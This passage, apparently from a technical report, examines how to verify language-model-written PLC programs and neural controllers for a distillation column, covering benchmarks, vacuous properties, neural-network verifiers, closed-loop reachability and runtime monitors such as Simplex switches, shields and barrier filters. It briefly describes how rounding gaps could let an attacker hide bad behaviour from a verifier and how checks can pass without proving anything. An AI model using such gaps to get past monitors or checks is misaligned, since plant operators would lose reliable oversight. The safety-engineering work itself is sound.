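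The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 suggests that these completion rates will soon be out of date. The comparison between GPT-5.5 alone and the workflows is more informative. The extra checking produced no clear gain, since the 95% interval for the difference in completion rate between each workflow and the single attempt includes zero.

Difficulty depended mostly on how many jobs shared equipment. GPT-5.5 on its own completed 84% of the easy and medium cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs compete for the same devices or space. Of the hard motion-control cases that ran, 65% had a safety violation. PLCWorld contains no chemical processes, so these figures do not transfer directly to a column. Tripping a single column is probably closer to the easy tasks, and starting up several columns that share a steam supply is closer to the hard ones.

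### What the verifiers missed

The formal checks often produced no result. Agents4PLC's verification timed out on 69 of the 100 tasks, with a limit of two minutes per attempt. All 85 of its cases with safety violations came from those 69 programs, so the checker finished on none of the programs with violations. A longer limit might not help much. When Kim and colleagues reran 63 of LLM4PLC's timed-out checks with a five-minute limit, 61 timed out again.

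Agents4PLC verified the properties of 11 programs, which completed 37 of their 40 cases. The checker still reported a property violation in another 14 programs after the last attempt, and these completed 49 of 53 cases. No program in either group caused a safety violation. The numbers are small and the tasks differed, but passing the checker was no better a sign that a program worked than failing it. Some of the reported violations may have come from wrong properties, or from input combinations that cannot occur in the plant.

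The checks in the other workflows established less than their names suggest. LLM4PLC's model checker examined a model of the plan, which the language model had also written, rather than the final program. SemaPLC's checks passed the programs for 89 tasks, but those programs had safety violations in 81 of 414 cases.

Programs with timers are also hard to check. When Tu and colleagues checked SemaPLC's programs with PLCverif and nuXmv, the results for all 174 properties of programs with on-delay timers were inconclusive, mainly because the tools did not support the code or could not translate it. An owner who wants proofs should therefore restrict the language model to instructions that the checker supports, and treat any check that times out as a failure.

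### Spec2Control: connecting tested blocks

Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025), researchers at the automation company ABB, report much better results in *Spec2Control*. They gave GPT-5 written descriptions of 65 plant sections, including parts of a distillation system, and had it draw function block diagrams. It correctly made 98.6% of the connections for the control strategies and set 168 of 173 alarm parameters.

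The task was easier in one important way, because the model selected and connected blocks from a library instead of writing code. The scoring was also more lenient. Scripts compared each diagram with an expert-reviewed one, and nobody ran the diagrams against a simulated plant. Koziolek and colleagues excluded the additional Boolean expressions and timers from the comparison because engineers can arrange them in many valid ways. That logic includes interlocks, so the 98.6% is weak evidence that they were correct. Where the library lacked a safety feature, the model sometimes invented its own logic or omitted the feature.

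The reported labour saving of 94% to 96% also leaves out the time needed to check that a diagram is correct. Koziolek and colleagues estimate that checking takes a median of 43 minutes per section, and that building the diagram by hand takes two to three times as long. Adding the checking time to both manual and automated construction reduces the saving to between 63% and 72%. That is still large, and for ordinary control loops the library approach looks like the better use of a language model.

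### One misunderstanding in the program and the property

One PLCWorld task shows how a program can be wrong even when its proof is correct. A gripper holds a workpiece and must release it onto a receiver. Input X22 turns on when the receiver has the workpiece, but GPT-5.5's program treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready. The program waited for X22 before opening the gripper. The workpiece could not arrive until the gripper opened, so the program waited forever.

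In the Agents4PLC workflow, GPT-5.5 also wrote the properties, using the requirement and without seeing the code. The properties contained the same misreading and made X22 a condition for opening the gripper, so the program passed the check. The checker had no model of the plant and treated X22 as a free input. The program failed on the simulated plant under all three conditions.

A similar mistake on the column could be more dangerous. Suppose the 7-bar limit is an absolute pressure, but the transmitter reports gauge pressure, which is measured from atmospheric pressure and so reads about 1 bar lower. If the model doesn't correct for this, it will compare the reading with 7 in both the program and the property. The proof succeeds, and so does a test with an artificial signal of 7.1, but the real trip acts at about 8 bar absolute, where the relief valve opens.

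Checking code with a separate session of the same model gives little independence. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, had models write tests for PLC programs before any code existed, and kept the tests hidden from the session that wrote the code. In a trial on 24 tasks, 138 sets of tests ran reliably, but a program known to be correct passed every test in only 75 of them.

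An engineer should write the safety properties from the hazard study before seeing the program, and someone else should check the meaning and units of each signal against the instrument documents. GSI and CERN separated the roles in the same way. The language model can suggest properties the engineer has missed, but its suggestions should not replace the engineer's own. People also make mistakes when writing properties. PLC engineers who audited the 117 Agents4PLC benchmark tasks for Tu and colleagues found faults in the scoring criteria of 43. A later review also corrected tautologies, which are properties that no program could break.

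### Testing whether a property means anything

A verifier can accept a program while proving very little about it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating verified code, on general programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs in one benchmark, but only 1.9% of those had a proof tied to a separately stated specification. About 95% stated no required result. The method's prompt had not asked for one, so these figures show a weakness of acceptance as a measure rather than what the model can do.

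A stated result can also be too weak. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, the program should return the largest number in a list, but the property only requires the answer to be at least zero, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. Checking whether the property rejects answers known to be wrong exposes this fault.

Engineers can use mutation testing for interlocks, which means deliberately adding errors to a correct program and seeing whether the checker detects them. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) uses mutation testing to reject weak properties that language models write for computer chips. The table shows this technique applied to the repaired steam trip and the property "if `PHigh` is true, `Steam` is false".

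| Deliberate change | Does the checker report a violation? | What the engineer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a reset at high pressure | Yes | Nothing, since the property catches this fault |
| Change the limit behind `PHigh` from 7 to 70 bar | No | Write the property in terms of the measured pressure |
| Clear `Trip` as soon as the pressure falls | No | Add a property that keeps the steam off until a reset |
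| Never open the steam valves | No | Add a check that steam can flow |

Three of the four damaged programs pass, although the property looks complete and holds for the correct program. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, test sets that accepted the correct program rejected 73% of the damaged programs. Rejecting every damaged program does not prove that a set of properties is complete, and none of these changes would reveal the confusion between gauge and absolute pressure.

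### Turning a trained policy into rules

Engineers can also convert a policy that already exists as a neural network into checkable code. They run the network in many situations, record its inputs and actions, and fit a decision tree to the records. This is called distillation. The tree is a series of comparisons that a PLC can execute as `IF` statements. A very small one for the column might be:

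```
IF Pressure > 5.5 THEN TempSetpoint := 118.0;
ELSIF WaterTemp > 28.0 THEN TempSetpoint := 120.0;
ELSE TempSetpoint := 122.0;
END_IF;
```

A checker can prove that this program never writes a setpoint above 122 degrees, and that it always writes 118 when the pressure reading exceeds 5.5 bar. It cannot prove from these lines that the pressure will stay below 7 bar, because that also depends on the column. The proof applies only to the tree, so the plant has to run the tree even if it performs worse.

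*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) demonstrated the approach on a toy version of Pong and on a cart that balances a pole. In a later cart-and-pole experiment, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), the tree kept the pole up in all 50 test runs. However, it switched the force between fixed levels, where the network had adjusted it continuously, so the pole swung back and forth between two limits and the control effort rose. The small tree for the column has the same defect. If the pressure hovers around 5.5 bar, the setpoint will jump by up to 4 degrees each time the pressure crosses the threshold, and repeated cycling can fatigue the reboiler. Separate thresholds for lowering and raising the setpoint would reduce the switching.

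The performance lost by replacing a network with a decision tree varies greatly between tasks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed up to 1,024 end points per tree and found that the trees performed about as well as the network on most tasks but much worse on two complex simulated walking and running tasks. On a simulated power grid, the tree in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) earned 23.3% more reward than the network it imitated. But it briefly overloaded a line in one scenario, so a better average score is not evidence that the tree respects every limit.

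Larger trees can copy a network more closely but are harder to review. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) came close to the network's performance with at most 31 decision points, which an engineer could read in a few minutes. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) had about 1,800 decision points for each agent. No engineer could meaningfully approve a tree of that size by reading it, though a model checker may be able to handle it.

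## Verifying a neural network controller directly

An owner who runs the neural network itself instead of a decision tree fitted to it can still prove some facts about the network. Once trained, a typical feed-forward network is a fixed formula made of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons, so whether its output can exceed a given value is a mathematical question. For small networks, a computer can often answer it.

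### Bounding the output of a small network

The engineer first defines a box, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each input. On the column, the box might cover pressures from 4.5 to 6 bar and cooling water temperatures from 10 to 30 degrees. The requirement might be that the temperature setpoint stays at or below 122 degrees everywhere in the box. Running the network on sample readings can reveal a violation, but it cannot rule out violations between the samples.

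A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how a verifier covers the whole box:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

*h*₂ = ReLU(0.5 − *x*)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number unchanged. Suppose *x* ranges from 0 to 1 and the requirement is that *y* is at most 0.6. For any *x*, at least one of the two neurons outputs zero, so *y* is the distance between *x* and 0.5. Its true maximum is 0.5, so the requirement holds.

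Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, carries a lowest and a highest value through each step. Since *x* − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.5, and so does *h*₂. Adding the two highest values gives a bound of 1 on *y*. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the calculation has lost the fact that the two neurons are never large together. Splitting the range at 0.5 recovers it:

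| Range of *x* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two halves cover every value of *x*, so *y* never exceeds 0.5, which proves the requirement. The analysis improved while the network stayed the same. An engineer who gets "unknown" from a verifier has therefore learned nothing about whether the network is safe.

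Branch-and-bound verifiers automate this procedure. They calculate a bound, split any part of the box where the bound is too loose, and discard the parts that already satisfy the requirement. They stop when no parts remain, when they find a real counterexample, or when time runs out.

The strongest tools need fewer splits because they compute tighter bounds. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines and keep those lines as formulas in *x*. In the example, the upper lines are *h*₁ ≤ 0.5*x* and *h*₂ ≤ 0.5 − 0.5*x*. When the tool adds them, *x* cancels and the bound is 0.5 without any split. In larger networks the lines leave gaps, so the tools still have to split. Each neuron that might be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

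### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition, runs neural network verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost with fixed time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main benchmarks for the previous year. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and answered 94% of the questions. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 92%.

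| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
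| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

These results are encouraging for plant controllers, which tend to have few inputs. Some of the ACAS Xu questions originally took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all of them within a limit of 116 seconds each. Splitting the box was essential. A deliberately simple entry that calculated straight-line bounds without splitting proved only 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold.

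The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every verification problem for the largest network, probably because each one concerned small changes to a single picture. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, were much harder. α,β-CROWN failed to solve 77 of the 200 problems for very small transformers within 100 seconds.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The winner did so once and nnenum 58 times. Another tool did so 955 times, after a late programming error. One tool answered "holds" to all 200 transformer questions. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that always gave this answer would have scored full marks. An owner who relies on a verifier's proof should obtain it from two unrelated verifiers.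 In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### CERN's cooling-tower controller

CERN has tried to verify the kind of network that might run a column. Cooling towers at its Large Hadron Collider must keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits while using little energy. A model-predictive controller can do this but needs too much memory and computing power for a PLC, so engineers trained a network to imitate one. The network has four hidden layers of eight neurons each. It reads three temperatures and chooses a fan speed and one of three operating modes: ventilation (fan on), showering (fan off) or bypass.

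Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, checked six properties with three tools. PLCverif, which CERN also uses for interlocks, read the PLC code directly. Z3 is a general-purpose solver, and nnenum is a verifier for neural networks. Times are in seconds, and the first two rows are averages over several checks. A dash means the tool could not check the property.

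| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network can select each mode | 4,932 | 454 | Under 1 |
| The fan can reach each range of speeds | 6,162 | 1,741 | Under 1 |
| In ventilation mode the fan runs at 60% to 100% | 2,469 | 1,049 | – |
| Rising temperatures do not end ventilation mode | 144 | 727 | Under 1 |
| The calculation of the mode does not overflow | 11 | – | – |
| Slightly different inputs do not change the mode | 3,517 | 2,820 | – |

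The tools found counterexamples for every property except the one about overflow, but not all of the counterexamples indicated faults. In the first two rows, a counterexample is the desired result because it is a set of temperatures that produces the mode or speed in question. The last property must fail somewhere, because a network that uses more than one mode has boundaries between them.

At certain temperatures, the network selected ventilation but set a fan speed outside the permitted range. A simulator of the Siemens PLC reproduced the error, confirming that the fault was real. The temperature property also failed, but that result is harder to interpret because the printed checks are inconsistent. The fan-speed check codes ventilation as mode 0 and the rising-temperature check codes it as mode 2, so at least one does not match its description. The code is publicly available as *Verification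 of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program* (2023), so others can repeat the checks.

The fastest way to check all six properties was to test every input combination. With temperatures in steps of a tenth of a degree, there were only 273,921 combinations, which took 288 seconds to test. This would not work for the column. A controller with 12 inputs and 50 possible values for each has about 2.4 × 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about eight billion years to test at the same speed.

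None of the six properties concerns the temperature of the water leaving the tower, which the controller is meant to regulate. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left such a property to future work. CERN's slides on the study, *BE ICS activities*, mark the network as not yet deployed.

### Differences between the verified and the installed network

Most verifiers prove facts about a formula in exact arithmetic, but the installed network rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor that adds many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order from one run to the next.

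*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the installed network therefore differs mathematically from the verified one, and that an attacker could use the difference to hide bad behaviour. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help unless the plant's computer uses it too.

Rounding has also caused trouble in VNN-COMP. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another got credit for disproving it. In 2026 they tested every counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks, and did not let a borderline counterexample overrule another tool's proof. According to Ladner and colleagues, results extremely close to a limit may still depend on the details of the calculation.

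An engineer can allow for ordinary rounding by proving a stricter limit than the plant needs. In the two-neuron network, the requirement that *y* is at most 0.6 has a margin of 0.1, far more than any rounding error there, but would have none if the limit were 0.5. This precaution assumes that the network has no huge parameters that nearly cancel, like those in the 32-bit example, so the engineer should check for them.

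Translation can introduce larger differences than rounding. To use nnenum, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had to convert the parameters from the PLC code by hand, remove the final step that turns scores into mode probabilities, and split the network in two. After the split, nnenum could not check properties that involve both mode and fan speed. They recommend using PLCverif on the PLC code while it is fast enough, then switching to a network verifier and checking the results with a simulator. Because a simulator can confirm a counterexample in one run but cannot confirm a proof, the engineer should at least compare the outputs of the two versions on many inputs after a translation.

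### From the network's output to the plant's behaviour

Proving that a controller's output stays within a safe range does not prove that the plant stays safe. Take a crude model of the column in which the controller acts every five minutes and each action changes the pressure by *u* bar. If *e* is the pressure's deviation from 5 bar, then

*e*ₖ₊₁ = *e*ₖ + *u*ₖ

Suppose one controller applies *u* = −0.5*e* and another, because of a sign error, applies *u* = +0.5*e*. Both limit *u* to between −0.5 and 0.5, so both pass a check of the output range. Starting from 5.4 bar, the first controller brings the pressure to 5.2 and then 5.1. The second raises it to 5.6, 5.9, 6.35, 6.85 and 7.35, and trips the column within 25 minutes.

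To distinguish the two, a verifier has to analyse the closed loop, the network and the plant's equations together over time. It starts with a set of possible plant states, such as every pressure between 4 and 6 bar. It bounds the network's output over that set, uses the plant's equations to calculate which states the plant could reach before the next action, and repeats the process from those states. The result is called a reachable set. If no part of it overlaps the forbidden region, no run from the starting set can enter that region during the period covered.

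The calculated set is usually larger than the true one, and the excess can grow at every step. For the good controller, when *e* is between −1 and 1, *u* is between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic adds the two ranges, which gives a next *e* between −1.5 and 1.5, although the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. Over the next two steps the calculated limits widen to ±2 and then ±2.5. The last range includes pressures above the 7 bar trip point, so the proof fails, even though the true range has shrunk to within an eighth of a bar of 5 bar.

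As in the two-neuron network, this happens because interval arithmetic has lost the link between *e* and *u*. Better tools carry formulas forward, so that *e* − 0.5*e* simplifies to 0.5*e*. With a real network and a nonlinear plant, the formulas are only approximate, and errors from each step carry over into the next.

Another approach is to find a region of safe states that no single control step can leave, rather than follow the plant through time. A plant that starts inside such a region stays there indefinitely, by the same reasoning as in k-induction with *k* = 1. The safety certificates in VNN-COMP are networks that describe these regions, and three verifiers settled all 12, finding six valid and six invalid. Two tools also answered every question about the stability of the quadrotor controller, but the proofs apply to a small network's approximation of the quadrotor's motion.

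### The ARCH-COMP results

A second yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, includes a category for closed loops with neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that verifying a network on its own is already NP-complete. No known method is therefore fast in every case. The closed loop adds the plant's equations and many repeated steps to the problem. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, whose networks had at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

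| Task | Plant states | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following one that brakes | 6 | 5 s | Four tools verified it in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 5 s | Two tools verified it, in 33 s and 58 minutes |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | One tool verified it, for a smaller starting range |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool verified it |

The slower of the two quadrotor proofs required splitting the starting range into 1,024 boxes. A third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only with a starting range 100 times narrower in each direction. Simulations of the docking spacecraft looked stable, but one tool's reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach could verify the docking only after the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety limit, which depends nonlinearly on position and speed.

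The 2026 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the list of solved benchmarks hardly changed, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some. So closed-loop verification seems to be advancing more slowly than verification of networks alone.

The training method can greatly affect how long verification takes. In one robot obstacle-avoidance task, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. An owner who wants a proof should therefore choose the training method with verification in mind.

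A closed-loop proof also depends on how often the controller acts. In one pendulum task, three tools verified a controller that updated its output every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool treated the output as changing continuously and found a violation. A proof for a column controller that acts every five minutes would not cover the same network running every minute.

The number of steps is manageable for the column, with 96 in an eight-hour shift compared with 50 in the quadrotor task. The number of plant states is a bigger obstacle. A model with a temperature and a composition for each of 30 trays has 60 states, five times as many as the largest benchmark. A simplified model with a handful of states might be feasible to verify, but the engineers would have to bound its error against the real column, including on days when the condenser is fouled, and add that error to the proof as a disturbance.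 If the error is large, the reachable set will probably include the trip point and the proof will fail.

### Why "control well" is hard to prove

The steam trip has a simple requirement that covers most of its purpose: if the pressure is above 7 bar, the steam is off. The controller has to keep the product pure, save steam, avoid wearing out the valves and leave spare capacity for disturbances. These aims conflict, and the right balance changes with prices and weather. A cost function can rank moves but does not define which are acceptable, so a verifier has no complete requirement to check.

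Engineers can still write down parts of a specification. The most obvious part is a limit on the setpoint, but there is little reason to prove that the network obeys it, since a simple limiter after the network enforces the same range at run time. A more useful property to prove is that if the pressure reading rises and all other readings stay the same, the temperature setpoint should not rise. A limiter that checks one output at a time cannot enforce this, because the property compares two runs of the network.

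VNN-COMP's new file format can express such comparisons. A 2026 benchmark tested the aircraft networks for properties of this kind, called monotonicity, and four tools found a violation in all 50 cases. The result suggests that owners should check for this kind of sensible behaviour rather than assume that training has produced it, but it does not show how common the fault is, because Ladner and colleagues do not explain how the designers chose the cases.

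Retraining also invalidates a proof about the network, which applies to only one set of parameters, but it does not affect the proof about the trip. The owner should therefore treat a proof about the network as evidence that the controller will make fewer demands on the trip, not as a reason to weaken the trip.

### Language models

Nobody has a comparable proof that a language model will behave safely when it runs a plant, partly because language models are so large. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied a bounding method to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, to test whether the predicted next token (a word or part of a word) stayed the same when the numbers representing the text changed very slightly. The method certified 20 of 50 samples for changes within a radius of 0.002.

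Even those certificates are not strict proofs, because the method relies on estimated bounds multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, none of the 150 checks on GPT-2 gave a wrong certificate, but this is only test evidence. The models an owner would consider today have billions of parameters.

Language models pose other obstacles that better verifiers would not remove. A controller's readings are numbers, so a box of pressures and temperatures corresponds to real conditions in the plant. A language model reads text, and most points in a box around a sentence's numerical representation do not correspond to any sentence. Two shift notes with the same meaning may also have representations that are far apart. Each token in a GPT-2 reply is one of 50,257, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies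 of 20 tokens. Someone would have to define, in a form that a computer can check, which of them are safe instructions for an overheating column.

Despite this pessimism, narrow properties can still be useful. In VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies them. One of the benchmark's two tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated rephrasings and found the smallest box containing all their numerical representations. The verifier then had to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

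The two best tools answered all 1,080 questions within the limit of 20 seconds each. The property held in 418 cases and failed in 662, although some of the failures may occur at points that no real sentence produces. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems. A plant could train one to recognise requests to bypass a trip and pass them to an operator. The proof would cover the small classifier and the rephrasings inside each box, but not rephrasings outside the boxes or the language model that converts the sentences.

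## Supervising the controller and falling back to a trusted one

An owner who cannot verify a learned controller can still limit its actions with a simpler mechanism that engineers can verify. The proofs then concern only that mechanism and the plant, so the approach works whether the controller is a small network, a language model or a product whose supplier keeps its design secret.

Training alone does not set such limits. In reinforcement learning, engineers can add a cost for entering an unsafe region and train the controller to keep the expected total cost below a chosen value. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), this guarantee is only statistical, because violations can still occur while the average cost over many runs stays low. In a simulated chemical batch process in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement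 Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), the best controller that acted directly on the plant broke more limits than the ordinary recipe, and its batches took longer.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture came out of a practical problem with upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never installed a proven process improvement. The improvement needed only simple changes to a few hundred lines of ladder logic, but the last attempt to modify that code had stopped the whole process. Simplex lets engineers install new software on a running plant and keep the plant safe if the software is faulty.

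On the column, the learned controller proposes setpoints for tray temperature and reflux. Engineers have verified a fallback controller, which uses conservative setpoints and cuts the steam flow as the pressure rises. A runtime monitor checks the plant's state every few seconds and selects which controller's output reaches the conventional loops. The fallback does not have to make good product. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a ground-collision avoidance system for aircraft, whose fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

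The monitor's decision depends on the recoverable set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as a set of permitted states from which the fallback controller can keep the plant within the set indefinitely. A permitted state may lie outside this set. For example, when the column's pressure is 6.95 bar and rising fast, it is still below the 7 bar trip point, but the fallback controller could not stop the rise before it reached that point.

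In each cycle, the monitor checks whether the plant would still be recoverable after the learned controller's command. If so, the command passes; otherwise, the fallback takes over. The monitor does not have to assess whether the command is a good one, which may be impossible, as Sha (2008) points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. His real-world example of this design is the Boeing 777, which has complex, optimised software for normal flight and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should fly only where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

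According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software in such a design cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. On the column, for instance, a learned controller that uses up all the processor time must not delay the monitor.

Finding the recoverable set can be the hardest step. Engineers may start with a small region where they have proved that the fallback works, then add every state from which the fallback reaches that region within a time *T* without breaking a limit on the way. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out this construction formally. During operation, a monitor can check whether the current state is recoverable by simulating the fallback forward from it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous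 CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can replace the proof that the fallback is safe. The safety argument then depends entirely on the checks, so the plant model they use has to be right.

A small recoverable set makes the learned controller less useful. If engineers can show that the fallback recovers only from pressures below 5.6 bar, the fallback will take over each time the optimiser moves towards 5.8. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem for mobile robots by giving the monitor several fallback controllers to choose from.

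### The switching threshold on the column

A common way to set the threshold is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the plant could move before the monitor can respond. Suppose the column's pressure can rise by at most 0.02 bar per second, the monitor reads it every 5 seconds, and the fallback needs 10 seconds to stop the rise. The monitor has to switch no later than

*p* = 7.0 − 0.02 × (5 + 10) = 6.7 bar

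The 0.3 bar margin does not depend on the trip point, so a column that trips at 9.5 bar would have to switch to the trusted controller by the time its pressure reaches 9.2 bar.

If the engineers have underestimated the rise rate by half, the true rate is 0.04 bar per second. The table starts from the worst case, in which the pressure passes 6.7 bar just after a reading.

| Time | Event | Pressure at 0.02 bar/s | Pressure at 0.04 bar/s |
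|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Pressure passes the threshold unseen | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 s | Monitor reads it and switches | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| 7.5 s | Fallback is still taking effect | 6.85 | 7.0, and the trip closes the steam valve |
| 15 s | Fallback stops the rise | 7.0 | 7.3 if there were no trip |

At the higher rate, the monitor detects the problem and switches correctly, but the column still shuts down. The threshold should have been 6.4 bar. This error is systematic, so the monitor will switch too late whenever the pressure rises that fast, causing demands on the trip that the owner expected the monitor to prevent.

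Even with the right rate, a threshold of 6.7 bar leaves no margin. If the transmitter can read 0.05 bar low, the threshold has to fall to 6.65 bar. The 10 seconds also have to include the time the hot reboiler keeps making vapour after the steam valve starts to close.

The monitor also needs to run on its own clock, because the learned controller writes setpoints only every five minutes. At 0.02 bar per second, the pressure could rise by 6 bar between two of its commands.

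### Shields for discrete actions

A shield can supervise a controller that chooses from a short list of actions, such as starting a pump or raising the steam by one step. The shield is a table, calculated in advance, of the actions that are safe in each state, and it blocks all others before they reach the plant. Engineers build it from a finite model of the plant. They mark the forbidden states, then remove every action that could lead to one. Any state left without a safe action also becomes forbidden, and they repeat the process until nothing changes.

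Suppose the column's pressure must stay below 6.5 bar. Raising the steam lifts the pressure by half a bar before the controller's next action and by another half a bar after it, whatever that action is. At 5.8 bar, a check that looks only one action ahead would let the controller raise the steam, because the pressure would reach only 6.3 bar by the next action. The shield blocks the increase because the pressure would then rise to 6.8 bar, and no later action could prevent it.

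A shield is quick to use because the plant's computer only looks up an answer in a table, but that table can be too large. Dividing each of ten measurements into 20 bands gives about 10¹³ states, so shields suit sequences of a few valves and pumps better than a whole column.

### Control barrier functions

For continuous commands such as a steam flow, engineers can use a control barrier function, *h*(*x*), which is positive or zero when the plant state *x* is safe and negative when it is not. If the plant follows the equation d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, every command has to satisfy

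∇*h*(*x*) · [ *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u* ] ≥ −*γ* *h*(*x*)

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, and *γ* is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The plant may approach its limit, but it has to do so more and more slowly, and at the limit itself *h* may not fall any further. The filter takes the learned controller's command *u*_L and solves a smallest-correction problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_L‖² subject to the inequality above

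A safe command passes unchanged. An unsafe one moves to the nearest value that satisfies the inequality.

On the column, let *h* = 6.7 − *p*, *γ* = 0.02 per second, and *u* be the steam flow in tonnes per hour. Suppose the condenser can handle 10 tonnes per hour, and each extra tonne per hour raises the pressure by 0.01 bar per second. At 6.2 bar the inequality allows a rise of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 bar per second, so the steam flow may be at most 11 tonnes per hour. If the controller outputs 11.5, the filter reduces it to 11. At 6.7 bar the limit is 10.

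The calculation is easy, but finding a valid *h* may be hard, because in every safe state some command that the valve can deliver has to satisfy the inequality. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* that constructing such functions requires significant manual effort and restrictive assumptions.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter looks further ahead. It solves almost the same problem as a model-predictive controller, except that its aim is to change the learned controller's command as little as possible:

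minimise ‖*u*₀ − *u*_L‖² over *u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*_N₋₁

The states *x*₁ to *x*_N that the model predicts must all stay within the plant's limits, each command must be within the valve's range, and *x*_N must lie in a terminal set where engineers already know how to keep the plant safe. The filter applies only *u*₀ and solves the problem again at the next step. On the column, it would accept a higher temperature setpoint only if some later sequence of moves could still bring the pressure back under control. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) applies a related look-ahead test to setpoints from a language model.

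| Mechanism | What engineers have to supply | Work during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | A verified fallback, its recoverable set and the worst rate of change | A comparison, or a short simulation |
| Shield | A finite model of states and actions | A table lookup |
| Barrier function | Equations for the present rate of change, and a valid *h* | A small optimisation |
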